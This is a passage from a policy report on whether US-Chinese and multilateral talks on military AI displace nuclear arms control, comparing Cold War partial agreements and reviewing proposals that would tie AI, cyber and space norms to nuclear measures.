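Neither the divergence of the two sets of talks in 2024 nor their progress in the autumn of 2026 settles whether AI talks displace nuclear ones. There are also only a few events to judge from, and they took place under two American presidents with very different methods. The participants' own explanations help a little. Participants cite Taiwan, shared risks from AI, the size of arsenals and great-power status, and none of them describes AI as either a replacement for nuclear talks or a way into them. But governments choose which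 reasons to publish, and one that was using AI talks to avoid nuclear ones would be unlikely to say so.

A common political cause fits the most facts. It explains why both subjects revived in a year of summits, and why a three-way nuclear promise could appear without any three-way work on AI. It fits 2024 less well, when the subjects diverged, unless China chose to protest through the talks it valued least. To argue that AI displaced nuclear arms control, one must also assume that a nuclear measure was within reach and that somebody let it go because of AI. So far nobody has identified such a measure.

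The next dispute over Taiwan should reveal more about how the AI and nuclear talks are linked than another friendly summit would. If Trump approves the arms package and China drops both the AI channel and the nuclear dialogue, that would suggest that both depend on the wider relationship, and that AI talks are no more "siloed" than nuclear ones. If China drops only the nuclear dialogue, as it did in 2024, the evidence will come from Washington's reaction. Continued American requests for nuclear talks would mean that Washington was treating AI as a separate subject. If it stopped asking and cited the AI channel as proof that the danger was under control, that would be the first good evidence that AI talks are displacing nuclear ones.

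## What earlier partial agreements did to the larger ones

AI diplomacy is only a few years old, but the Cold War provides a longer record. In 1963, and twice in the spring of 1972, governments concluded an easier agreement while discussing a harder one. One of the easier agreements set rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships, and most technology norms also concern conduct. The other two each banned part of what the harder agreement would have banned.

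### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. They had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958. In the preamble, which appears in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, they said they were "determined to continue negotiations" toward a ban on all tests.

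Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2003), a research group in Washington, show that the full ban failed mainly over inspections. In 1958 scientists from both sides calculated that 170 monitoring posts could detect nine in ten underground explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But a small explosion can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, at first about 20 times a year. It later lowered that number to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the fear at the centre of Coe and Vaynman's theory.

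The full ban was therefore already failing when the three governments turned to the partial one. Eisenhower had proposed a partial ban, covering atmospheric tests, in April 1959, and the Americans raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev held out for a full ban. Once he gave way in July 1963, the governments needed only 21 days of talks to reach a signed treaty, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with diplomats. Talks on a full ban did not end when the partial ban was proposed in 1959, which suggests that easier agreements do not displace harder ones just by being available.

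A government can earn credit with an ambitious proposal that it expects to fail, as well as with an easy promise. One document shows that in January 1959 the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission wanted to offer a ban on atmospheric tests and leave underground tests for later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that public relations required Washington to keep proposing a full ban, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms.

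### What happened underground

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 528 nuclear tests in the atmosphere and 1,528 underground, and most of the underground tests took place after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier period includes a pause from November 1958 to September 1961, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing.

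Harold Macmillan's former chief scientific adviser wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that both sides tested at a far greater annual rate after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it. For the Soviet Union this is doubtful. The Arms Control Association's totals work out at about 16 atmospheric tests a year from 1949 to 1962, and about 18 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1990. But the treaty clearly didn't slow testing.

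The Limited Test Ban Treaty may have entrenched underground nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. They approved it only on condition that the White House met their demands on nuclear testing and on better ways to monitor the treaty. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty made underground tests "a routine event". To secure the partial ban, the White House accepted more of the testing that a comprehensive ban would have ended.

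### Whether the treaty quieted the public

Before 1963, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests worried many Americans. Strontium-90 had turned up in wheat and milk, and in late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing. Public worry then faded quickly. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

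Boyer gives several reasons. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and underground tests were out of sight. Nuclear power stations gave the atom a friendlier image, and under the theory of deterrence, large arsenals might keep the peace. Then the protest movement turned to Vietnam.

The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* remarked on the change of mood in January 1964, more than a year before the major escalation in Vietnam, so the Vietnam War can't have started the decline. But the editor attributed the change to the end of the Cuban crisis and better relations with Moscow as well as to the treaty. Some of the relief was reasonable, since war had become less likely.

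This is the best historical example of the credit mechanism. Fallout had brought together people who feared for their children's health and people who wanted to stop the arms race. The treaty gave those worried about health most of what they wanted, so the opponents of the arms race were left to campaign about explosions that nobody could see.

Public pressure returned in the late 1970s as anti-nuclear groups revived, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, but the full ban did not follow. Jimmy Carter had opened new talks on a ban in 1977, but American and British officials who opposed it worked together to obstruct them, according to Carter's chief negotiator. Ronald Reagan let the talks lapse in 1981, while the protest movement was growing.

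Without the partial treaty, the three governments almost certainly would not have banned all tests in 1963. The documents support this well, because they record the disagreement over inspections and the Joint Chiefs' opposition. Whether a full ban would have come a few years later is much more speculative. Continued fallout would have kept up the pressure for one, but the military's opposition and the disagreement over inspections would have remained. Historians can show that the treaty was one reason the pressure fell, but not that more pressure would have led to a full ban.

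A full ban in the 1960s would have been valuable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* suggests that an early ban could have prevented the hydrogen bomb and the small warheads that let one missile carry several. By 1963 it was too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, but the point about small warheads is plausible. Against this possible loss stands a definite gain. A 2001 American government study tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone, and the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it. (France and China did not sign and carried on, China until 1980.)

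### How the full ban finally came

The UN General Assembly called unanimously for negotiations on a full test ban in November 1993. They began in January 1994 but made serious progress only after May 1995, when the NPT's members extended that treaty indefinitely, according to Hall's *30 years later* (2026). The timing reflected the NPT's coming expiry, since countries without nuclear weapons could make its renewal difficult. As part of the extension, members set a 1996 deadline for the test ban. The 1963 treaty had set no deadline in its preamble, and SIPRI's *Ten Years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 1963–1973* (1973) called the preamble's promise "a dead letter".

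The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, 33 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but the treaty still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Washington and Moscow threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

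### Biological weapons before chemical ones

For most of the 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968, Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons first. Armies had used chemical weapons in war and kept them to deter others from using them, so a ban on them would need reliable verification. Biological weapons had less military value, and the United States gave up its own in 1969 without waiting for a treaty.

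Opponents of a separate biological weapons treaty argued that it would delay a chemical one. Governments could point to a success, and the harder chemical negotiations would lose the momentum of the biological ones. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed separating the two until March 1971, then reversed their position and presented their own draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

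The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention answered the objection in the text. Under Article IX, which NTI reproduces, each party "undertakes to continue negotiations in good faith" towards early agreement on banning chemical weapons and destroying existing ones. This made a legal duty of what the 1963 preamble had stated as an aim. Article XII required members to meet five years after the convention took effect and review whether they were carrying it out, "including the provisions concerning negotiations on chemical weapons" (quoted in Pearson, *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*). That gave other governments a date on which to complain if nothing had happened.

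Even so, the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993, almost 21 years later. Problems with verification explain the delay better than the critics' warnings do. Chemical weapons are easy to hide in a civilian chemical industry, and for most of that time Moscow would not let foreign inspectors in. In 1987 it accepted inspectors for a treaty on medium-range missiles. Macmillan's former adviser emphasises in The New York Review of Books that Soviet leaders made that choice for political reasons, not as a result of technical talks. The same change in Moscow probably did more for the chemical ban than anything written in 1972.

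If governments had kept biological and chemical weapons in the same negotiations, both bans would probably have waited until the end of the Cold War. The threat of losing the biological ban would have forced a chemical one only if some government wanted the biological ban badly enough to accept both. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, so it had little left to trade. The delay is an inference from what governments wanted at the time, and there is less evidence for it than for the 1963 case.

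It is also hard to tell how much Article IX achieved. It set no deadline or penalty, and governments might have kept negotiating without it because many feared chemical weapons. At the least, it made it difficult to claim that the biological treaty had settled the matter. One weakness of the biological treaty was its lack of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. The chemical treaty took two decades longer but does provide for inspections.

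### Moscow, May 1972

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided, and aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed it on 25 May 1972, during Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow.

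The next day Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT I, the first limits on long-range nuclear forces. It consisted of a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. In the preamble to the freeze, the two governments looked ahead to "active negotiations" on further limits (Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972)).

Kühn and Williams use the naval agreement as a model for behavioural arms control, but the order of events doesn't suggest that it helped produce the missile limits. The SALT talks began in 1969, a year before Moscow agreed to discuss incidents at sea, and different people conducted them. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says naval staffs settled the matter in two nine-day sessions and kept it "out of the political limelight". The naval rules were signed on 25 May, a day before the missile limits,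 so they could hardly have reduced incidents at sea in time to help. At most, the naval talks may have made captains more careful in the preceding months and so helped prevent a collision that could have spoiled the summit.

There is just as little sign that the naval talks displaced limits on missiles. They took a few weeks of naval officers' time, and nobody appears to have argued that making the seas safer was a reason to leave missiles unlimited.

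SALT I would very probably have gone ahead without the naval agreement. The navies would probably have reached theirs without SALT, perhaps a little later, because neither wanted to lose ships by accident. Better relations helped produce both agreements, as did a summit that gave negotiators a deadline. The same was true of the AI and nuclear promises of 2026. This counterfactual is the best supported of the three because it rests on the dates of the agreements and on who negotiated them.

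The naval rules might have helped later talks by preventing a crisis, but that is almost impossible to test. They outlasted the launcher freeze and American membership of the missile defence treaty, but did not bring those limits back. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that American and Russian delegations celebrated the rules' fortieth anniversary together in 2012. By then the freeze had long since expired and Washington had left the treaty.

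### Alva Myrdal's criticism

Alva Myrdal represented Sweden in the Geneva disarmament talks for twelve years and came to think that the two superpowers were not negotiating seriously. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that they were playing a cynical game against the rest of the world. Kruzel's review summarises her charge that the superpowers adopted half-measures, which gave an illusion of progress and helped to keep the arms race going. Myrdal wrote that SALT, for example, had "institutionalized" the competition. Boyer explains that this charge had force because the launcher freeze left the United States free to fit its missiles with several accurate warheads each.

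Myrdal accepted partial measures, and in a 1967 speech she included "a whole series" of them in the path to disarmament (Wilson Center Digital Archive). She objected to measures that stopped halfway or bound only weak states. She wanted a full test ban to come early because, unlike the planned NPT, it would also require something of the superpowers (Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*).

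The historian Lawrence Wittner offers the best reply to the charge that partial agreements were meant to preserve the arms race. If they were, they failed, since the partial test ban led to the NPT, SALT, later treaties that cut missiles, and finally the full test ban. These treaties and unilateral cuts, both backed by popular pressure, reduced the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to roughly 12,500, according to the ZNetwork version of his article.

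But the total number of nuclear warheads did not peak until the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the partial test ban and a decade after Myrdal's book. Myrdal's account fits the record up to 1976, and Wittner's fits the record after 1986. The main change in between was in the Soviet leadership. The early treaties may have helped by giving Mikhail Gorbachev and Reagan definitions and experienced negotiators, but they had not been enough on their own.

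Kruzel instead replies that governments compete and cooperate at the same time. A state that wants some restraint and some new weapons will sign partial agreements without intending to deceive anyone. That fits Kennedy, who was flexible about inspections and plainly wanted more than he got. Myrdal's charge better fits the officials who obstructed Carter's talks, but they were working against their own president, which is not quite what Myrdal described.

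### What separates the cases

| Easier agreement | Harder agreement | Gap | Promise to continue | Likely effect on the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Full test ban, 1996, not in force | 33 years | In the preamble, no deadline | None in 1963, possibly a delay later |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | 21 years | Legal duty with a review, no deadline | Little or none |
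| Incidents at sea, 25 May 1972 | SALT I, 26 May 1972 | One day | None | Little or none |

Three cases that differ in so many ways are too few to isolate a cause. The most useful difference is probably whether the easier agreement removed the harm that made people want the harder one. The partial test ban did, because it ended most fallout. The ban on biological weapons did not address the fear of chemical weapons, nor did safety rules at sea address the fear of missiles. A promise of human control over nuclear weapons would then weaken demand for warhead limits mainly if people wanted those limits because they feared that a machine might start a war.

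It also matters whether the harder agreement was negotiated separately. SALT was, with its own staff and its own reasons to succeed. In 1963, by contrast, the same negotiators who were failing to agree on a full nuclear test ban settled for a partial one, and the three governments did not resume joint talks on a full ban until 1977. Officials who discuss AI and warheads in a single forum could likewise settle the part they can agree on and stop negotiating the rest.

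A written duty to keep negotiating looks weaker than its supporters might hope. Governments made that promise in 1963 and again in 1972, and both times the larger agreement took decades. The 1995 promise to finish a test ban worked quickly. It had a deadline about a year and a half away, and the nuclear powers made it when they wanted other countries to extend the NPT permanently. Those countries granted the extension before the test ban was finished, and have had no comparable leverage over the ban's entry into force since.

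## Proposals to keep technology norms tied to nuclear measures

Few current proposals for tying AI, cyber and space rules to nuclear measures have the deadline or outside leverage that helped produce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Some proposals aim to prevent technology rules from replacing nuclear measures, while others would improve technology policy without affecting the nuclear agenda.

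### Scholars' proposals for East Asia

Mokry addresses substitution most directly. The Toda brief asks East Asian governments to encourage dialogue that links technology governance with strategic stability, so that progress on AI and space "reinforces, rather than displaces, broader disarmament goals". The brief doesn't say what the link would consist of, so a government could meet the request through discussion alone.

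Most of Mokry's other recommendations would make sense even if nobody feared that technology norms would replace nuclear arms control. Mokry recommends that governments talk to China about crisis communication and incident prevention, and exchange information on doctrine and major military activities. Mokry also recommends that civil society groups hold more Track II talks (between unofficial experts) and Track 1.5 talks (which also include officials in a private capacity), and look for overlap between China's stated principles and existing disarmament norms.

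Mokry recommends that UN bodies use forums that cover arms control and new technology together, and rely on reporting and peer review where binding verification is not possible. Peer review may be the most useful of these for keeping technology norms from displacing nuclear arms control. States without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Singapore, can ask what a Chinese or American report leaves out, and can decline to praise a government's AI policy when the review concerns its arsenal.

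Jiang makes eight recommendations to China and the United States, the first of which most clearly links AI to nuclear measures. It calls for the two leaders to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and for their officials to discuss the subject in a resumed strategic stability dialogue. The officials would compare what each side means by human control and examine how it could be lost, for example through interference by a third party. AI would then give the two governments a reason to reopen nuclear talks.

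Three other recommendations concern nuclear forces directly:

- Neither side would attack AI in the other's nuclear command systems, including by corrupting its data. Jiang admits that the two would first have to work out which shared civilian and military systems this covers.
- Neither would put nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms. They would start by keeping such weapons out of the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and other disputed areas, then consult other countries, and eventually discuss a treaty.
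- Each would carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. They would share whatever lessons they can discuss openly.

The ban on unmanned platforms is the only proposal that would restrict a type of nuclear weapon. It would have to define "unmanned" carefully, because a cruise missile also flies without a crew. A worldwide ban would conflict with Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The fail-safe reviews need no agreement, so a deadlock could not stop them.

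Jiang also wants the two governments to keep talking about nuclear posture, and reports an argument from some Chinese experts that a no-first-use policy would simplify command systems and relieve time pressure. A country that will only retaliate, and is confident its weapons would survive an attack, can take the time to check a warning. This argument connects AI safety to no-first-use, which Beijing has wanted since the 1990s. But Jiang does not ask China for a ceiling or a warhead count, so the proposal links AI to risk reduction and doctrine, but not to the size of arsenals.

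*Imagining a Future Arms Control and Disarmament Regime in Asia* (Akiyama, 2026) goes further towards disarmament. The paper, by an academic at Hitotsubashi University and published by a research centre at the University of Tokyo, assumes that Asia will not soon have numerical arms limits like those between Washington and Moscow. It proposes a four-layer regime, the first three layers of which cover nuclear risk reduction, military conduct, and guardrails on AI, cyber operations, space and missile defence.

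One idea in the second layer would help with the blank screen described earlier by giving commanders an alternative to guessing. Governments would agree on "playbooks" under which certain anomalies, such as an unexplained satellite outage, automatically lead to a hotline call before any military response.

The fourth layer links the other three to disarmament. Asian governments would present their hotlines and cyber rules at NPT conferences alongside demands for disarmament, keep working towards a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia, and set up a regular Asia Nuclear Dialogue. Akiyama says the goal is "not to substitute risk reduction for disarmament". But governments could build the first three layers without the fourth, because none of them depends on it. Like the broader argument that norms complement arms control, the proposal rests on a hope that habits of restraint will make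 deeper limits feasible.

Akiyama expects middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and Australia to lead efforts to build a layered regime. They rely on American nuclear weapons for protection but also advocate disarmament, so they want a regime that doesn't force them to choose between the two. That gives them a strong motive to build it, but probably also limits how hard they would press Washington about its arsenal.

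Ariga is concerned that Northeast Asian governments discuss missile defence, space and cyber operations separately, although a crisis could spread from one to another within minutes. Ariga proposes regular meetings of mid-level defence and intelligence officials, which could continue after a change of leader. The proposal also includes a shared agenda on corrupted warning data and ambiguous interference, and agreed routines for consultation after an incident.

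This general technology proposal explicitly recommends routines over ambitious new treaties and is not tied to nuclear limits. It also builds mainly on cooperation among the United States, Japan and South Korea, which have shared warnings about North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023. Better routines among allies might prevent a false alarm, but they would have little effect on whether China discusses its warheads.

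### What Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asian governments have proposed

In the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), fourteen countries, including Japan and South Korea, told the NPT's members that managing new technologies "is not a direct implementation of article VI", which contains the treaty's disarmament obligation. They added that technology work can support that obligation, for instance by improving verification.

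Under this proposal, a nuclear-weapon state may report safeguards on AI in its warning systems but may not count them as disarmament. The paper also asks these states to report regularly on how they are reducing technology risks, as part of their reports on nuclear doctrine and risk reduction. It wants them to promise human control, conduct independent fail-safe reviews and refrain from interfering with one another's nuclear command systems.

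The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which includes Japan and the Philippines, gave technology much less space in its March 2026 paper. New technologies and cyber capacities share one line in a list of eleven risk-reduction measures. But the Initiative asked for more on reporting. It wanted nuclear-weapon states to disclose the number, type and status of their warheads, to report in 2028 on targets for cutting them, and to let the 2030 conference review progress. The 2026 conference ended without a text, so it did not adopt those dates, although any government could still volunteer a report.

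Japan otherwise tends to deal with technology norms and nuclear measures in separate papers. It co-sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution *Steps to building a common roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons* (2025), which does not mention AI. The resolution calls on the three states with the largest arsenals to negotiate and says risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. The Assembly passed it by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

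In February 2026 Japan endorsed REAIM (2026), the outcome document of the third summit on military AI. The document does not mention nuclear weapons. Its 28 paragraphs cover topics including testing, legal reviews, audit trails and training. They state that AI should support human judgement, not replace it, and that governments should consider crisis-communication arrangements. The document presents REAIM as a complement to other initiatives on responsible military AI, not to nuclear arms control.

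The 2024 document from the Seoul summit made this link, calling for human control over nuclear weapons "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The 2026 text does not repeat that promise, but it says it builds on the Seoul document, so the promise may still apply by reference.

Covering military AI and nuclear measures in separate papers is not evidence of neglect. Japan helped submit its nuclear recommendations to the NPT conference seven weeks after the REAIM summit, and different officials probably handle the two subjects. The practical danger is that Britain, France and Pakistan, the nuclear-armed states that endorsed the REAIM document, can cite a record on military AI that includes no nuclear commitment. NPT reporting would not fill this gap for Pakistan, which is not a party to the treaty.

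The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) act together on nuclear weapons but not on military AI. Malaysia introduced a resolution on behalf of all eleven about the Bangkok Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia, according to a UN transcript. Only two members, the Philippines and Singapore, are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of governments that have endorsed the 2026 REAIM document on military AI.

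ASEAN has an unusually concrete nuclear request it could attach to talks on AI, which is that the five NPT nuclear powers sign the protocol to the Bangkok Treaty. The protocol would give the treaty's members legally binding security assurances. Some of the five have repeatedly said they are willing to sign, but by 2025 none had, according to Akiyama. If China or the United States wants Southeast Asian support for its AI rules, ASEAN could ask when it will sign. ASEAN does not appear to have tried this, and the larger powers might not want its support enough to sign.

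### A complaint from Hiroshima

The closest thing to a direct accusation that AI pushed a nuclear subject aside also comes from Japan. In 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set up a panel of fifteen experts, some from the five NPT nuclear powers, to look for a path to a world without nuclear weapons. After the panel had met four times, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center complained in *International Group of Eminent Persons to make proposals next summer* (2024) that it had not directly addressed abolition and was mainly working on the risks of AI.

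*Stepping Back from the Nuclear Precipice* (2025), by the International Group of Eminent Persons, makes 33 requests, and only about four concern human oversight, AI, cyberattacks or other new technology. The panel asked Russia and the United States to keep New START's limits while they negotiated a successor. It asked China, France and Britain to discuss what each means by minimum deterrence, which might show outsiders why Beijing thinks it needs more warheads without requiring it to give a number. The same list includes talks on AI in nuclear command.

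Michiko Kodama, of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors' organisation, had wanted the panel to discuss leaving the American nuclear umbrella. The recommendations never mention the umbrella, so they would still disappoint her. Support for nuclear deterrence is a more likely reason for the omission than the panel's attention to AI. The same article reported that some members approved of deterrence, and the government that convened them relies on it. Tatsujiro Suzuki, an abolition researcher at Nagasaki University, told the newspaper that the panel's direction on AI was "not wrong".

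Japan submitted the text by the International Group of Eminent Persons to the NPT's members in 2025 and, according to UNODA, submitted the group's recommendations again in 2026. Governments therefore received one document covering both AI and warhead limits, but no rule in it tied progress on one to progress on the other.

### Proposals from elsewhere

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty, which outlaws the weapons completely, wrote the main AI norm on nuclear weapons, though one might expect them to be the most suspicious of AI norms. UN General Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the original sponsors of the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and all six have joined the ban treaty.

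The UN General Assembly text addresses the worry that AI norms could displace nuclear disarmament. Its demand for human control applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and its preamble says that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should contribute to risk reduction "in support of nuclear disarmament" (UN General Assembly). These phrases make it harder to present human control as sufficient, but they don't require anyone to negotiate.

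Only nine countries voted against the AI resolution, while 45 voted against a resolution supporting the ban treaty in the same session. At least 36 of those 45 therefore did not vote against the AI resolution. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China and Pakistan abstained, and that Pakistan complained that the text ignored AI risks outside nuclear command systems.

Other groups have made appeals that cover both technology norms and nuclear measures. The British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration* calls for new arms control negotiations, lower alert levels and an end to cyber operations against nuclear command. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, endorsed a conference statement that such challenges can no longer be governed in isolation. In its *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), the Asia-Pacific Leadership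 Network hopes that fail-safe measures could lead to new dialogues on arms control. This is plausible where a review finds a danger that one country can't fix alone, such as a missile test that looks like an attack.

Experts disagree about how much the NPT should address these technologies. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* argues for fuller discussion of their military and civilian uses within the treaty. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects resistance and even backlash over AI in nuclear command, and would begin with AI that helps international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material. That might build some cooperation, but it is a general technology proposal and would leave the command systems for later.

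### Five ways to make the link

These proposals use or suggest five designs. Each blocks a different mechanism of displacement.

| Design | Mechanism it blocks | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| One forum for both subjects | Moving nuclear issues into talks without inspectors | Everyone in the forum, from two governments to all NPT members |
| Parallel tracks | AI talks using up nuclear negotiators' time | Each government on its own staff, and rivals on meeting |
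| A written duty to continue nuclear talks | Credit for an easy promise | Every state that adopts the technology promise |
| Joint reporting | Counting better conduct as success while arsenals grow | Each government that reports |
| Technology promises confined to nuclear systems | Credit for a promise that does no nuclear work | The nuclear-armed states concerned |

Another option is to discuss nuclear weapons and AI in a single forum. Jiang's stability dialogue would do this between two countries, and one meeting could also take up Kühn and Williams's mixed set of proposals. It is hard to set nuclear questions aside when the same forum covers AI. But negotiators may still settle the easy issues and stop there, as they did in 1963.

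Such proposals may also block technology norms that are easier to agree on. InDepthNews (2026) reports that language on AI in nuclear command disappeared from the draft text of the 2026 NPT conference, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. The whole text then failed, largely because Washington insisted on a passage about Iran that Tehran would not accept, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Even if Russia had accepted the AI language, it would have failed with the rest of the text because of the dispute over Iran.

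A two-country forum avoids that veto, but the dispute over Taiwan can still disrupt it. China broke off nuclear talks in July 2024, and if human control had been discussed only in those talks, there would probably have been no statement on it that November. Jiang's version partly avoids this problem because the leaders would reaffirm the principle themselves and leave only the details to the dialogue.

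One proposal is to run AI and nuclear talks on **parallel tracks**. China and the United States have roughly this arrangement now, at least on paper, with an AI dialogue that came out of trade talks and a separate nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen. A nuclear track is safest with its own staff and timetable. For example, the new UN group on disarmament verification will have 21 experts and hold four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029, whatever happens to AI talks.

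Keeping nuclear and technology talks on separate tracks doesn't stop a government from abandoning one and pointing to its good behaviour in the other. Separate tracks also protect diplomats' time only if a foreign ministry has enough staff for both, and a small ministry may send the same two people to each.

The UN texts say that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, but this doesn't oblige states to do anything. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention did impose a duty, but it set no deadline. When the American and Chinese presidents next reaffirm human control, they could add that their officials will meet on nuclear weapons by a particular month. A breach would then be obvious without inspectors.

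Finding someone to insist on the date is difficult. Countries without nuclear weapons lack the leverage over a bilateral promise on AI that they had over the NPT's extension, though they could make their endorsement of wider AI rules conditional on a nuclear meeting. Even then, the officials might do no more than read prepared statements.

Under the Stockholm Initiative's approach, a government would describe its safeguards on AI in the same report as its nuclear policy. If the report also followed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's recommendations, it would include an entry for the number of warheads. Readers would then easily notice if a government wrote at length about AI but left that entry blank.

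This design is the easiest to adopt, because governments can start without waiting for others. It could fail if the three pages impress readers. The rule that technology work doesn't count as disarmament reduces that risk, as does giving other countries time to ask questions. China would probably leave the line blank, since it holds that each state should decide what to disclose. The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT might not report at all.

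**Promises confined to nuclear systems.** Jiang and the Stockholm Initiative both propose that nuclear-armed states promise not to interfere with one another's command systems. Such a promise would itself be a form of nuclear risk reduction, so a government that made it would deserve some credit. If it did displace another nuclear measure, less would be lost than if a broader technology norm did so.

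A promise about nuclear command looks much more like arms control than a set of principles on drones does, so it may be a more convincing excuse for avoiding warhead limits. The more the norm reduces nuclear danger, the easier it may be to present as enough. The promise could also fail if the two sides disagree about which shared systems count as nuclear or can't tell whether an intruder has left.

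### The objection that a nuclear deadlock would block useful AI rules

Governments have failed for years to agree on warheads. If they make AI rules wait for a nuclear agreement, they may get neither, and officers will go on using AI in warning systems with no agreed safeguards. Russia has already asked for the issue of AI in nuclear command to wait for wider talks on strategic stability, which had not begun at the time.

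UN votes give the objection some support. In committee, the general resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, while the one on AI in nuclear command passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Klare. Mentioning nuclear command may have cost about fifty votes, even though the resolution set no conditions about warheads. (The two texts differed in other ways, so the subject may not explain the whole gap.)

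In the invented treaty example from the start of this report, the total expected cut in danger was 7% even when the norm displaced the treaty. Suppose the governments instead agree that neither will take effect without the other. Together they would cut the danger by 25%, but at the treaty's original 20% chance of taking effect, the expected cut is only 5%. A strict link would have to raise that chance above 28% to produce an expected cut of more than 7%.

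The strict link is meant to stop the norm from displacing the treaty, but its result is worse than that displacement unless it raises the treaty's chance above 28%. The threshold is 36% if the norm would have had no effect on the treaty, and 44% if the norm would have helped it.

Linking a technology rule to a nuclear treaty could improve the treaty's chances if one side wanted the rule enough to accept warhead limits in return. A rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons would be a weak incentive, because the United States and China both say they already practise it. A ban on interceptors in orbit would be a much stronger one, since China wants a ban and the United States has something to give up. Strict linkage therefore makes more sense for space and missile defence than for AI.

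This objection has less force against most of the proposals here because they don't need a strict link. Suppose governments adopt the norm and attach only a duty to meet on nuclear weapons by a certain date, and this halves the damage, so that the treaty's chance falls to 15% instead of 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, compared with 7% for the norm alone. If the clause led governments to reject the norm, the cut would be 4%. The clause is therefore worth adding as long as the risk that it leads to rejection is below 25%.

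Nobody knows how likely a clause linking technology norms to nuclear measures is to put governments off, but mild clauses seem to deter few. Japan's resolution, which says that risk reduction can't replace disarmament, passed with only five votes against. The AI resolution says much the same, and none of the opponents who explained their votes objected to that sentence. A clause with a date would require more of governments and probably meet more resistance.

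Leaving nuclear weapons out does not guarantee support. The Seoul document, which included them, won more endorsements than its 2026 successor, which omits them. American policy on AI changed between the two, so the omission may have had little effect either way. Still, anyone who defends the omission as a way to win wider agreement has to explain why endorsements fell.

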